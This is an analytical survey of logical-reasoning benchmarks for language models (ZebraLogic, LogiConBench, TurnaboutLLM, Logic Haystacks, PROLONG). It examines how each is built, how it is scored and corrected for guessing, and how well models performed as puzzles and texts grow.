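| 4 | 25% | (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 | 0.40 |

The correction also magnifies sampling error. On 400 true-or-false items, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The corrected score is then 0.10 with a margin of about 0.10, so the result could come from guessing alone.

The formula assumes that a model either solves an item or guesses evenly among all the options, which is often untrue. A model that always rules out two of four options and then guesses scores 50%. The formula converts this to 0.33, although the model has fully solved no items. A model that picks tempting wrong options can score below chance. RoBERTa's 17.1% on LogiQA's "if P, then Q" questions becomes −0.11, which is impossible for a share of items solved.

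Biased items cause a different problem, because a model can beat the chance score without using the premises. Always answering "true" on FOLIO scores 38.5%, which the formula converts to 0.08. ReClor's options-only scores showed a much larger bias. It helps to set c to the score of the best method that ignores the premises, but the result is only a rough guide, since a model may use the shortcut on some items and reason on others.

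### How ZebraLogic builds a puzzle

A ZebraLogic puzzle has N houses in a row and M attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Each attribute has N values, and every house gets a different one. Lin and colleagues generate the puzzles with a program:

1. It picks M attributes, always including the name, and fills the grid at random. This grid is the solution.
2. It lists every clue that is true of the solution. A clue can place something in a numbered house, put two things in the same house or in different ones, or describe their order or distance. "The coffee drinker and the tea drinker are next to each other" is one example.
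3. It picks a clue at random and tries removing it. Direct clues, such as "The tea drinker lives in House 3", are more likely to come up.
4. A solver checks whether the remaining clues still allow only one solution. If they do, the clue goes, and the program tries another.
5. It stops when removing any remaining clue would allow a second solution.

ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of the 25 sizes from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6, with the number of houses given first. The average puzzle has 10.4 clues. The prompt includes one worked example, and the model must return its reasoning and the completed grid in a fixed format.

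### Solving a puzzle with three houses

The paper's main example has three people (Eric, Peter and Arnold), three drinks (milk, water and tea) and three hobbies (photography, cooking and gardening). The six clues, in shortened form, are:

1. Arnold doesn't live in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer doesn't live in house 1.
4. The cook lives next door to the milk drinker, on the left.
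5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker doesn't live in house 2.

Clue 4 is the best place to start. It puts someone to the left of the milk drinker, so milk can't be in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so milk is in house 3. Eric therefore lives in house 3 (clue 2), and the cook lives in house 2 (clue 4).

Arnold isn't in house 1, and Eric is in house 3, so Arnold is in house 2 and drinks water (clue 5). That leaves Peter and tea for house 1. Photography can't be in house 1, and house 2 has the cook, so photography goes in house 3 and gardening in house 1.

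| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

Every clue is necessary. Without clue 3, for example, the gardener and the photographer could swap houses.

The formulas behind the clues take some care, as they did in FOLIO. The formula that Lin and colleagues print for clue 4 requires the next house to have milk if the cook is in house 1 or 2, but it doesn't cover a cook in house 3. The solver also needs the unstated fact that the last house isn't to the left of anything, which the paper mentions in a footnote.

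### From 216 grids to 139 quadrillion

Eric can live in any of the three houses, Peter in either of the remaining two, and Arnold in the last, so the names can go in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. The drinks and hobbies can also each go in 6 orders, independently of the names and of each other. The puzzle above therefore has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible grids before any clues are applied.

N values can be ordered in N! ways, so a puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids. Three houses and four attributes give 6⁴ = 1,296 grids. Four houses and three attributes also make 12 cells, but give 24³ = 13,824 grids, so adding a house to a three-by-three puzzle enlarges the answer space more than adding an attribute does. The largest size, six by six, has 720⁶ grids, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

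The smallest puzzles, 2 × 2, have only four possible grids, so guessing would solve one in four, as on a four-option exam question. Lin and colleagues sort the puzzle sizes into four groups, and guessing would solve about 6.5% of the group with the smallest puzzles. It would solve about 2% of all 1,000 puzzles, so correcting for it would not change the overall score much.

### Why more answers need not mean more work

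The size of a puzzle's answer space is the number of grids that are possible before reading the clues, so it doesn't measure how quickly the clues narrow them down. A six-by-six puzzle has 139 quadrillion possible grids. But if it came with 30 direct clues, such as "The tea drinker lives in House 3", giving five of the six values for each attribute, a solver could copy out the clues and fill the remaining cells by elimination.

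Lin and colleagues therefore use a second measure, based on the solver Z3. When Z3 can't deduce the next value directly, it tries one and follows the consequences. If this leads to a contradiction, called a conflict, it goes back and tries something else. The researchers run Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and average the number of conflicts. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by reasoning forward from the clues, as in the three-house example, while one with many needs a lot of trial and error.

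The conflict count is a better estimate of the work a puzzle takes, but it is specific to Z3's method. A person or a language model might find a shortcut that Z3 misses, or struggle with a step that Z3 does instantly. The count does track how much some models write. OpenAI's o1-preview produced about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, though the token count levelled off above 30 conflicts.

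Human solving times grow much more slowly than the answer space. In a 2024 post introducing the benchmark, Lin and colleagues report that one of them averaged about 15 seconds on a 2 × 2 puzzle, a minute and a half on a 3 × 3, and 10 to 15 minutes on a 4 × 4. From the smallest puzzle to the largest, the number of possible grids grows about 83,000-fold, while the solving time grows only 40- to 60-fold. This is one person's experience, but it fits how people solve such puzzles, since each good deduction eliminates a large share of the grids at once.

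Difficulty can also change while the answer space stays the same. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) adds irrelevant clues, or red herrings, to puzzles in several languages. The red herrings lowered the share of 4 × 5 puzzles that OpenAI's o3-mini solved by 15 ± 7 points, although the number of possible grids stayed at about 8 million. With five red herrings, o3-mini solved 42% of these puzzles, compared with 88% of ZebraLogic's puzzles of roughly this size. *MultiZebraLogic* attributes the whole difference to the red herrings, but a 15-point effect seems too small to explain a 46-point gap, so the puzzles probably differ in other ways too.

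The two can also come apart in the opposite direction, as in TurnaboutLLM, where having more candidate pairs did not lower accuracy.

### The 2025 results

The table shows the share of grids that models filled in without any errors in Lin and colleagues' tests. "Small" means fewer than 1,000 possible grids, "Medium" up to a million, "Large" up to 10 billion, and "X-Large" anything above that. The guessing rows follow from the puzzle sizes.

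| Model or method | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o, any of 128 attempts | 99.7% | 92.9% | 49.0% | 7.0% | 69.1% |
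| Guessing, one attempt | 6.5% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Guessing, any of 128 attempts | 81% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 26% |

Lin and colleagues call the drop from left to right the "curse of complexity". Larger models did better on small puzzles, but even Llama 3.1 405B solved almost none of the Large ones. Reasoning models did far better, apparently because they wrote far more before answering. o1-preview averaged about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, while GPT-4o wrote about 540 visible ones. o1 still failed on more than half of the X-Large puzzles, and its scores may be slightly inflated because the researchers ran it three times and kept the best result.

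GPT-4o's score of 69.1% is the share of puzzles it solved in at least one of 128 attempts. This measure is close to meaningless on the Small puzzles, since 128 random guesses would solve 81% of them. It is much more informative on the Medium puzzles, where guessing would solve only 2% and GPT-4o solved 92.9%. GPT-4o could therefore often reach the right grid, but not reliably.

GPT-4o was also bad at identifying which of its answers were correct. Combining the 128 attempts by majority vote gave 37.6%, and asking the model to check its own work gave 33.0%. A program could pick out the correct grid, though, because checking a completed grid against the clues is easy. The 69.1% is therefore a realistic estimate of what GPT-4o can do for someone who has such a program, while 31.7% is the relevant figure for someone who sees only one answer.

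A correct grid doesn't guarantee correct reasoning either. Lin and colleagues found visible explanations from o1 that ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for Bob, then correctly put him in house 3 without mentioning house 2. The model may have ruled out house 2 in its hidden reasoning, or guessed and checked the result later.

### Whether the limit has held

Lin and colleagues thought their results suggested "inherent constraints in current LLM reasoning capabilities". On ZebraLogic's own puzzles, newer models overcame most of these constraints within months. The technical report *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (September 2025) gives ZebraLogic scores for seven reasoning models. It doesn't split the scores by puzzle size, but a model's total score sets a minimum for its score on the X-Large group. A score of 97.5% means 25 wrong answers out of 1,000. Even if all 25 were among the 200 X-Large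 puzzles, the model would have solved 87.5% of that group.

| Model | All puzzles | Lowest possible X-Large score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Thinking | 96.1% | 80.5% |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 92.7% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 62.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 90.9% | 54.5% |

The right-hand column assumes that the report used all 1,000 puzzles and counted whole grids. If so, all these models beat o1's 42.5% on the largest puzzles, and Qwen3 at least doubled it. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), published the same month, lists scores of 89.1% for Kimi K2 and 56.3% for GPT-4.1. Both are higher than the 33.4% scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in July 2024.

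The public leaderboard is more dated. In June 2026 its top entry was still a version of o3-mini from January 2025, with 91.7%, so it is not a good guide to the best current score. The models in the table are also more than a year old. Current models are considerably stronger, and ZebraLogic probably can't rank them because scores are already close to the maximum.

Larger grids may still show a limit, but the evidence so far is inconclusive. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 puzzles from 7 × 5 to 8 × 10. The largest have about 10⁴⁶ possible grids. Open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters solved between 0% and 1.25% of the puzzles without help.

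These models could use at most 30,720 tokens per answer. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 0% because it reached that limit on every puzzle before giving a solution, so it might have solved some with a higher limit.

A tighter limit of 4,096 tokens distorted the same study's results on ZebraLogic. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B scored 35.5%, half the "instruct" version's 70.9%. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning made the model lose focus. A simpler explanation is that it ran out of tokens, since o1-preview needed more than 4,096 on average.

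The study's solver results support this explanation. In its main system, a language model translates the clues and a solver fills in the grid. Using this system, gpt-oss-20b got 33.5% of ZebraLogic's X-Large puzzles right under the 4,096-token limit. Under the higher limit, it got 94.2% right on ZebraExtreme, a smaller set of puzzles, each larger than any in ZebraLogic. The higher limit can explain this 61-point improvement, which came despite the puzzles being harder.

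The best version of this system, which uses the 24-billion-parameter model Devstral Small 2, solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic. Skaisgiris and colleagues call this a new record because they compare it with the leaderboard's 91.7%. Qwen3 solved 97.5% unaided, only four puzzles fewer. The system's score mainly measures translation, since the solver does the deduction.

Performance still declines with size on other kinds of grid puzzle. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 types of puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles per level. On Tents, Lightup, Keen and Dominosa, GPT-5 solved every puzzle at the three lower levels and none at the hardest. Some failures seem to have other causes, though. GPT-5 solved none of the five "easy" Solo puzzles but all five "normal" ones, which looks more like a problem with the answer format than with reasoning.

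Training on similar puzzles may also explain part of the improvement on ZebraLogic. A program can generate any number of zebra puzzles, so developers can train a model on them without using the test items. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system trained on 10,000 fresh puzzles in each of 40 rounds. It solved 93.2% of new puzzles from the same generator but 64.7% of ZebraLogic's, which use different formatting and categories. A high ZebraLogic score is good evidence that a model can solve zebra puzzles, but weaker evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar set of constraints.

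### Whole grids and single cells

ZebraLogic's main score requires an exact match, so larger grids offer more chances to fail, as longer proofs did in ProofWriter. If a model filled each cell correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve 0.95⁹ = 63% of 9-cell grids but only 0.95³⁶ = 16% of 36-cell grids. Its score would fall by 47 points with no change in its per-cell accuracy. Some of the "curse of complexity" could therefore come from the scoring.

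The independence assumption is too simple because errors in a grid come in groups. If a model puts Eric in the wrong house, it must also misplace whoever belongs there, so a properly completed grid never has exactly one mistake. With 95% of cells right, at least 77.5% of 9-cell grids are completely right, which is more than the 63% above. The minimum for 36-cell grids is 10%. The maximum for both sizes is 95%, reached when every failed grid is wrong in every cell.

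Strong models seem to be much closer to the maximum. The o3-mini entry on the leaderboard gets 95.7% of cells right. If its errors were independent, it would solve about 53% of ZebraLogic's puzzles, but it solves 91.7%. Evidently it makes many errors in the grids it fails, or leaves them blank. The calculation with independent cells shows how exact-match scoring can change a curve, but it exaggerates the effect for a model like this.

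A cell score gives partial credit, which helps to distinguish a nearly correct grid from a mostly wrong one, but it rewards guessing far more than a whole-puzzle score does. A random grid has on average one correct house per attribute, so half the cells are right in two-house puzzles and a sixth in six-house puzzles. Over all 1,000 puzzles, random grids would get exactly 25% of the cells right. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.7%, well below that. The most likely reason is that many of its answers were missing or unreadable.

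The leaderboard's scoring code on Hugging Face counts every cell of an unreadable answer as wrong. It also pools the cells from all the puzzles, so a 6 × 6 grid counts nine times as much as a 2 × 2 one. The X-Large group makes up 20% of the puzzles but 36% of the cells.

This explains why o1 has 81.0% of puzzles right in the 2025 table but only 78.7% of cells, even though a solved puzzle has every cell right. o1's failures were mostly on large grids, which count for more in the cell score, and some of its answers may have been unreadable. Averaging the cell scores puzzle by puzzle would remove the discrepancy.

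To find out why a model does worse on larger grids, researchers would need its cell accuracy for each size and the share of answers it failed to complete. The leaderboard's code already calculates the overall share of unreadable answers. If cell accuracy stays level while whole-grid accuracy falls, the scoring probably explains the drop. If both fall on completed answers, the model is worse at solving larger puzzles.

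### Finding every consistent set of labels in LogiConBench

A zebra puzzle has one solution. *LogiConBench*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 conference, includes a task in which several answers are possible and the model has to find them all. An item has between two and five statements, and the model must decide which combinations of "true" and "false" they could have without contradiction. Here is a simple case:

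- The lamp is on.
- The lamp is on and the door is open.

The second statement can't be true while the first is false, but the other three combinations are possible. The correct answer is therefore a set of three label lists: true–true, true–false and false–false.

With k statements there are 2^k label lists, and an answer is any selection from them. Every item in the benchmark has at least one consistent list and one inconsistent one, so selecting none of the lists or all of them is never correct. That leaves 2^(2^k) − 2 possible answers, which is 14 for two statements and more than 4 billion for five.

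The benchmark also has an easier task, in which the model is given one label list and classifies it as consistent or inconsistent. The table shows GPT-5's results on both tasks, given three worked examples with their reasoning. F1 gives partial credit, as in ProofWriter's enumeration task.

| Statements | Possible answers when listing all | Judges one list correctly | Lists all, exact match | Lists all, F1 |
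|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 254 | 92.4% | 50.5% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 65,534 | 93.0% | 29.9% | 83.4% |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 89.7% | 15.5% | 70.9% |

GPT-5 averages 34% by exact match, the best result among 14 models. Its F1 score is about 79%, so it usually finds much of the answer. When the number of statements rises from three to four, its exact-match score falls by 20 points while its F1 score rises slightly. One would expect this because exact match is the stricter rule and the answers are longer.

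The results on two statements are harder to explain. There are only four label lists to check, and GPT-5 judges a single list correctly 93.2% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right about 75% of the time, far more than 41.3%. Ten of the 14 models scored below the 7.1% expected from guessing. These models may have misunderstood the task, but there are also signs that the benchmark has problems.

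One is in the paper's worked example, which uses the statements "p or not u", "p", and "s and not p". It counts the labels false–true–false as consistent, but if p is true, "p or not u" must also be true. It also rejects true–false–false, which is possible when p, u and s are all false, so a model that answered this item correctly would be marked wrong.

The method for producing the labels may cause similar errors throughout the data. The program links statements in a graph and checks only the relations along the path between them. For example, "The lamp is on and the door is open" and "The lamp is on and the door is not open" both entail that the lamp is on, so the path between them can run through that statement. The relations on this path allow both to be true at once, because neither link involves the door. Under the published rules, the program would then accept a contradiction.

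It isn't clear how often this happens. GPT-5's exact-match score rose to 58% on items with short paths, which could be because shorter chains of reasoning are easier or because shorter paths give the program fewer chances to miss a constraint. Testing every combination of true and false for the underlying formulas would settle the question, and it would take a computer very little time because each formula has at most nine basic facts.

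Some of the scores also contradict each other. Without worked examples, Grok 4 Fast has an exact-match score of 7.2% on two statements, but its F1 score and its share of readable answers are both zero. Until someone rechecks the labels and the scoring, the 34% is weak evidence about how well GPT-5 reasons.

The results from judging single lists are easier to interpret because the paper reports consistent and inconsistent lists separately. With five statements and no worked examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku called nearly every list consistent, so it was right on 95.1% of the consistent lists and 2.4% of the inconsistent ones. The test has equal numbers of each, so its accuracy was 48.75%, which is about zero after correcting for guessing. If 80% of the lists had been consistent, the same behavior would have scored 77%, or a misleadingly high 0.53 after the correction.

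## How long the text is, and whether length or reasoning causes the errors

Most items in ProofWriter, FOLIO, ReClor and ZebraLogic fit on a page, but some newer benchmarks use texts of tens of thousands of words. A model that fails on one of these may have missed a premise, or found every premise and drawn the wrong conclusion. Longer items often need more reasoning as well as more reading, so a falling score doesn't show which of the two caused the errors.

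### Text supplied and text needed

The text supplied with an item is everything in the prompt, and the text needed is the part that determines the answer. The story about the record office is 89 words long, but a reader needs only two facts from it to work out whether Mara has a key: she is an archivist, and every archivist has a key.

The kind of text that remains also matters. In a detective story, a human author wrote it, and much of it bears on the plot. Benchmark builders who want longer items often add unrelated filler. Sileo (2026) notes in *Logic Haystacks* that they routinely use sentences from novels or from essays by the investor Paul Graham. A model can easily recognize and ignore such filler, but sentences about the same people and properties as the real premises are harder to ignore. The distractors in QMFOLBench showed the same contrast.

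### A contradiction in a detective game

TurnaboutLLM uses long text by human authors. In the *Ace Attorney* games, the player is a lawyer who reads a witness's testimony and presents a piece of evidence that contradicts it. *Danganronpa* has a similar task. Yuan and colleagues collected the games' text from a fan wiki and an online archive. They turned 306 of these tasks, called turns, into benchmark items, 269 from *Ace Attorney* and 37 from *Danganronpa*.

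Each turn has a list of witness statements, a list of evidence, and descriptions of the evidence and the characters. The model must name one statement and one piece of evidence that contradict each other. Some turns have several correct pairs, and any of them counts. The researchers wrote captions for images that a player would need to see. They also reworded some turns, filled gaps in the logic and removed turns with loose contradictions.

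In one published pair, the evidence is that shots were fired just after midnight on 25 December. The witness claims that they were fired when a woman said "It's almost Christmas!" Annotators wrote an inference tree for every turn, with facts from the text as leaves, everyday "if … then" rules above them, and the contradiction at the root. A tree for this pair in the same format could look like this:

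- **Contradiction:** the shots came both before and after the start of Christmas.
  - The shots came before the start of Christmas.
    - *Testimony:* they came as the woman said "It's almost Christmas!"
    - *Rule:* if someone says that it is almost Christmas, Christmas has not started.
  - The shots came after the start of Christmas.
    - *Evidence:* they came just after midnight on 25 December.
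    - *Rule:* if it is past midnight on 25 December, Christmas has started.

The first rule has exceptions, since the woman's watch could have been slow. The annotators chose to ignore unlikely exceptions and used rules that usually hold in the real world. In another pair, the evidence shows that a single blow caused the death, while a witness accuses someone of hitting the victim twice. These don't strictly contradict each other either, because one of the two blows might have done no harm. TurnaboutLLM therefore tests common-sense inference as well as deduction.

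The trees are in English, so a solver can't check them as it can check FOLIO's formulas. They do show how many reasoning steps each turn takes, 3.6 on average and at most 10. Five university students who were fans of the games did the annotation, which took about 20 minutes per turn and 100 hours in total. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed.

### Four prompts, from 537 to 44,000 words

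The researchers gave models the same turns with different amounts of text.

| Prompt | Average length | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 537 words | The testimony, and the names of the characters and evidence without their descriptions |
| Basic | 1,686 words | The testimony and all descriptions, plus a short excerpt from the story if the turn needs one |
| Chain-of-thought | 2,280 words | The same, with a worked example and an instruction to think step by step |
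| Full context | 44,000 words | The testimony and descriptions, with the story of the whole case so far |

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models:

- DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and three smaller models based on R1
- OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini
- two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1
- QwQ-32B, from Alibaba

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy with the basic prompt, at 45.72%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. This matches 123 correct answers on the researchers' 269 *Ace Attorney* evaluation turns, and no whole number out of 306 gives the same figure. The newest of the 12 models came out in April 2025, seven months before Yuan and colleagues presented the benchmark at a conference. Current models are much stronger, so 45.72% is a poor estimate of their accuracy.

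The chain-of-thought prompt had little effect, improving only the smallest of the five models without built-in reasoning. Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning than right ones, but difficult turns would produce both more reasoning and more errors, so this doesn't show that extra reasoning is useless. On one turn, GPT-4.1 wrote 111 tokens, considered a single piece of evidence and chose wrongly, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,418 tokens, narrowed the evidence to three candidates and chose correctly. A fair test of extra reasoning would give one model different token limits on the same turns.

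### Why the whole story helped some models

Adding the full story improved the results of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 by "approximately 15%". DeepSeek-R1 reached about 61% if this means percentage points, or about 53% if it means 15% of the original score. Either way, the best result on the benchmark is above 45.72%. The two Llama models, which are smaller, did worse with the full story than without it.

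Yuan and colleagues suggest that the large models benefited by finding relevant details in the long text. But the basic prompt already included an excerpt with those details whenever a turn needed one, so the models should not have needed to search for them. The story may have helped in other ways, such as by explaining why a piece of evidence mattered or hinting at what the lawyer suspected. It may also have helped the models recognize the game from their training data.

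Extra text caused errors for the Llama models. The basic prompt already contained all the information they needed, and they got fewer turns right when the prompt was made 26 times as long, although the question and the required reasoning stayed the same.

Researchers could test what causes the large models' gain by adding 44,000 words from a different case. If the gain disappeared, it must have come from the content of the right story. They could also give the models an original case in the same style, to see whether the story helps when the models can't have seen it before.

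### About 120 pairs, not 200

The published statistics for TurnaboutLLM are inconsistent about the size of its answer space. The table lists an average of 5.7 statements and 21.1 pieces of evidence per turn, which gives 5.7 × 21.1 ≈ 120 pairs. The text gives these averages as 11 and 38, which are the maximums in the table, and gives an average of 200 pairs.

An average of products can exceed the product of the averages if turns with many statements also have a lot of evidence. But an average of 200 would require an implausibly wide spread, with many turns close to the maximum on both lists and many others close to zero. The true average is probably not far above 120, so a random guess would be right about 0.8% of the time, or slightly more often because some turns accept several pairs.

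All the models except GPT-4.1 picked the right evidence more often than the right statement, even though there are almost four times as many pieces of evidence to choose from. A random guess would find the right statement about 18% of the time and the right piece of evidence about 5%. Yuan and colleagues repeat the same confusion when they explain this result by saying that there are usually fewer pieces of evidence. The reason models struggle with statements may instead be that a witness can make the same false claim in several neighbouring statements, only one of which counts as correct.

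The researchers sorted the turns into seven groups by number of pairs and found similar accuracy in each. This is plausible, because a piece of evidence obviously unrelated to the testimony adds several pairs but almost no work. With about 38 turns per group, though, a score near 45% has a margin of error of 16 points, so the result rules out a steep decline like the one on ZebraLogic's larger grids, but not a small one.

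In TurnaboutLLM, accuracy fell as the number of steps in the inference tree rose, so the number of steps is a better guide to difficulty than the number of possible answers.

### Whether the models remembered the games

The ablation prompt tested for memorization. A model given only the names of the evidence usually lacks the facts it needs, so a high score would suggest that it had memorized the game. Four models averaged about 15%, which Yuan and colleagues consider low. They conclude that the models had memorized very little, and add that the models' written reasoning shows them guessing the most likely evidence from its name.

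However, 15% is about 18 times the chance score. The names of the evidence items probably explain part of this. If a witness describes how the victim died, "autopsy report" is a good guess even without the report's contents. Memorization may explain part of it too. The fan wiki that supplied the testimony also lists the correct evidence to present, so a model trained on the wiki could have seen questions and answers together. The result doesn't show how much each contributed. Removing the descriptions may also have removed details that would have helped the model recall the answer, in which case the ablation prompt would underestimate memorization.

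Two other tests would be more informative:

- **Ask people who have never played the games.** If they also scored about 15% from the same 537 words, the names and testimony would be enough to explain the models' result.
- **Ask the model to continue the transcript.** If it reproduced the next line word for word, it would almost certainly have seen the game's text in training. Chung and colleagues used a similar test on DivLogicEval.

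Whatever its cause, the 15% is a more useful baseline than the chance score. If DeepSeek-R1 could get 15% of the turns right without the descriptions, the usual correction for guessing would lower its score from 45.72% to about 36%. This is approximate because the 15% is an average over four models, and DeepSeek-R1's own figure may differ.

### Shorter and longer detective stories

Two other benchmarks based on detective stories have far fewer possible answers. Sprague and colleagues released MuSR in 2023, using GPT-4 to write the stories from facts prepared in advance. Its murder mysteries are about 1,000 words long and have two suspects each, so a random guess is right half the time. Sileo points out that it is hard to check at scale whether such stories still support their answers.

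DetectiveQA (Xu et al., 2024) uses published detective novels that average more than 100,000 tokens, which is longer than TurnaboutLLM's full prompt. Its questions have four options, so a random guess is correct 25% of the time, much more often than in TurnaboutLLM. As with famous games, a model may also identify the murderer in a famous novel from its training data rather than from the supplied text.

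These stories differ in plot, vocabulary and the kind of reasoning they need. If a model does worse on a longer story, any of these differences could be the reason. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers need to keep the reasoning fixed while they change the amount of text.

### Finding one line among 2,048

Logic Haystacks does this with generated sentences. The model receives a numbered list of between 8 and 2,048 sentences and a hypothesis. It has to identify the sentences that contradict the hypothesis. Here is a simple example:

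- **L0:** All happy people are rich.
- **L1:** Mary is a happy person.
- **L2:** Nina is rich.
- **Hypothesis:** Mary isn't rich.

The answer is L0 and L1, which together entail that Mary is rich. L2 is a distractor that uses one of the same properties but has no bearing on Mary.

Each sentence comes with a first-order formula, which lets Sileo build long lists without accidental contradictions. The program starts with sets of 32 sentences and merges them in pairs. After each merge, it uses the theorem prover Vampire to check for contradictions. If Vampire finds one, the program removes one of the sentences responsible and checks again. The sets double in size at each stage until they contain up to 4,096 sentences. Generating the data took 12 days on a server.

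Vampire then finds a proof that the sentences contradict the hypothesis. The program removes each sentence in the proof in turn and checks whether a contradiction remains. If one does, there must be another proof that doesn't use that sentence, and the program discards the item. In the remaining items, every proof uses all the listed sentences, so there is only one correct answer. This avoids ProofWriter's problem with multiple proofs.

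The program makes shorter versions by removing distractors at random and keeping the relevant sentences. The proofs are therefore equally difficult, on average, at every length. A second set of versions replaces the distractors with sentences from Paul Graham's essays. Comparing the two sets shows the effect of distractors that resemble the evidence.

The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. All had near-perfect scores on simpler tests of finding a fact in at least 32,000 tokens of text, which is longer than the longest list here, at about 25,000 tokens. But they already performed poorly on Logic Haystacks at 128 sentences. On lists of 1,024 sentences, none of the three models in the main comparison scored above 20% when the answer consisted of two sentences.

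The models did much better when the filler sentences came from essays than when they were generated distractors. Gemini 1.5 Flash was clearly better than the other models with the generated distractors, but about the same with the essay filler. Unrelated filler can therefore make a model seem better at handling long texts than it is and hide differences between models.

Many of the published errors involve almost no reasoning. In one example, the hypothesis is that Marvin is a formal European. Line 587 ("Marvin is not curious, not formal") contradicts this, but Gemini 1.5 Flash chose a line about Michelle and Marvin hating each other, so it evidently found a sentence about the right person but not the relevant one.

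In a more complicated error, on a two-sentence item, the hypothesis is that Donald is Michael's sibling. According to line 80, Michael enjoys trail running, and according to line 987, he either is Donald's sibling or enjoys trail running, but not both. Together, these lines rule out the hypothesis. The model found line 80 but paired it with an essay sentence about teaching children to write instead of line 987.

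That answer scores one third. Sileo divides the number of correct lines the model names by the number of distinct lines in its answer and the correct answer combined, which here is one divided by three.

Logic Haystacks doesn't fully isolate the effect of length, because adding sentences also adds possible answers. When one sentence is correct, a random guess is right 12.5% of the time with 8 sentences and 0.05% with 2,048. This difference can explain only a small part of a large fall in accuracy. The age of the models is a more important limitation. The prompt also told them to answer without explanation, although asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference in early trials.

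### PROLONG and its growing proofs

PROLONG tests more recent models on problems where both the text and the reasoning grow. Al-Negheimish and colleagues write its problems in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules. The actual problems use meaningless names such as p and o1, but the researchers also give a readable version of one. In English, its rules are:

- An employee may access a system if the system is approved for them and they have had training.
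- A system is approved for an employee if it is authorized and the employee is verified.
- An employee is verified if they have passed a background check.
- An employee has passed a background check if someone has confirmed their identity.

The facts are that payroll and the HR portal are authorized systems, Alice has had training, and her identity is confirmed. The question is whether the program proves that Alice may access the HR portal. It does, and the longest chain has four steps: her confirmed identity establishes her background check, the background check makes her verified, being verified gets the portal approved for her, and that approval gives her access.

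The benchmark has 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22. Each program comes with one provable and one unprovable query, for a total of 2,400 questions and a chance score of 50%. The table shows the median program size at some of these depths.

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 133 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
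| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |
| 22 | about 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

A provable query at depth 22 takes about 2,400 rule applications, because these proofs are wide as well as deep.

The programs contain no filler in the usual sense, since every rule belongs to the proof. But about half the facts are irrelevant to any single query, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe every fact as necessary. The provable and unprovable queries concern different objects, and the program contains a set of facts for each. In the readable example, the fact that payroll is an authorized system doesn't affect whether Alice can access the HR portal.

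At depth 22, a provable query depends on half the facts, or about 3,190 of them. If a model handled each fact correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete the proof only 4% of the time. At 99.99%, it would succeed 73% of the time. A model can therefore fail most of these problems even if it rarely makes a mistake on any one fact.

### Results for eight models from 2026

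The researchers tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, three Qwen models, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all released between February and April 2026. They all did well on shallow problems, which shows they could read Prolog. Most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 through depth 12, then declined sharply between depths 14 and 16.

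GPT-5.5 did best. Its accuracy stayed high until depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The depth-20 accuracy is 34% after correcting for guessing. All the programs fit comfortably within the models' context limits, which range from 256,000 to a million tokens, so the failures don't come from text being cut off.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which appear in HyperLogic's results, so the point at which accuracy collapses may have moved. The task would be easy for a model with access to a Prolog interpreter, which solves even the largest programs in about half a second.

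As the problems grew, several models answered "unprovable" more often, although half the queries at every depth were provable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "unprovable" for 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its accuracy was therefore at most 47%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but its errors came mostly from a bias toward answering "unprovable".

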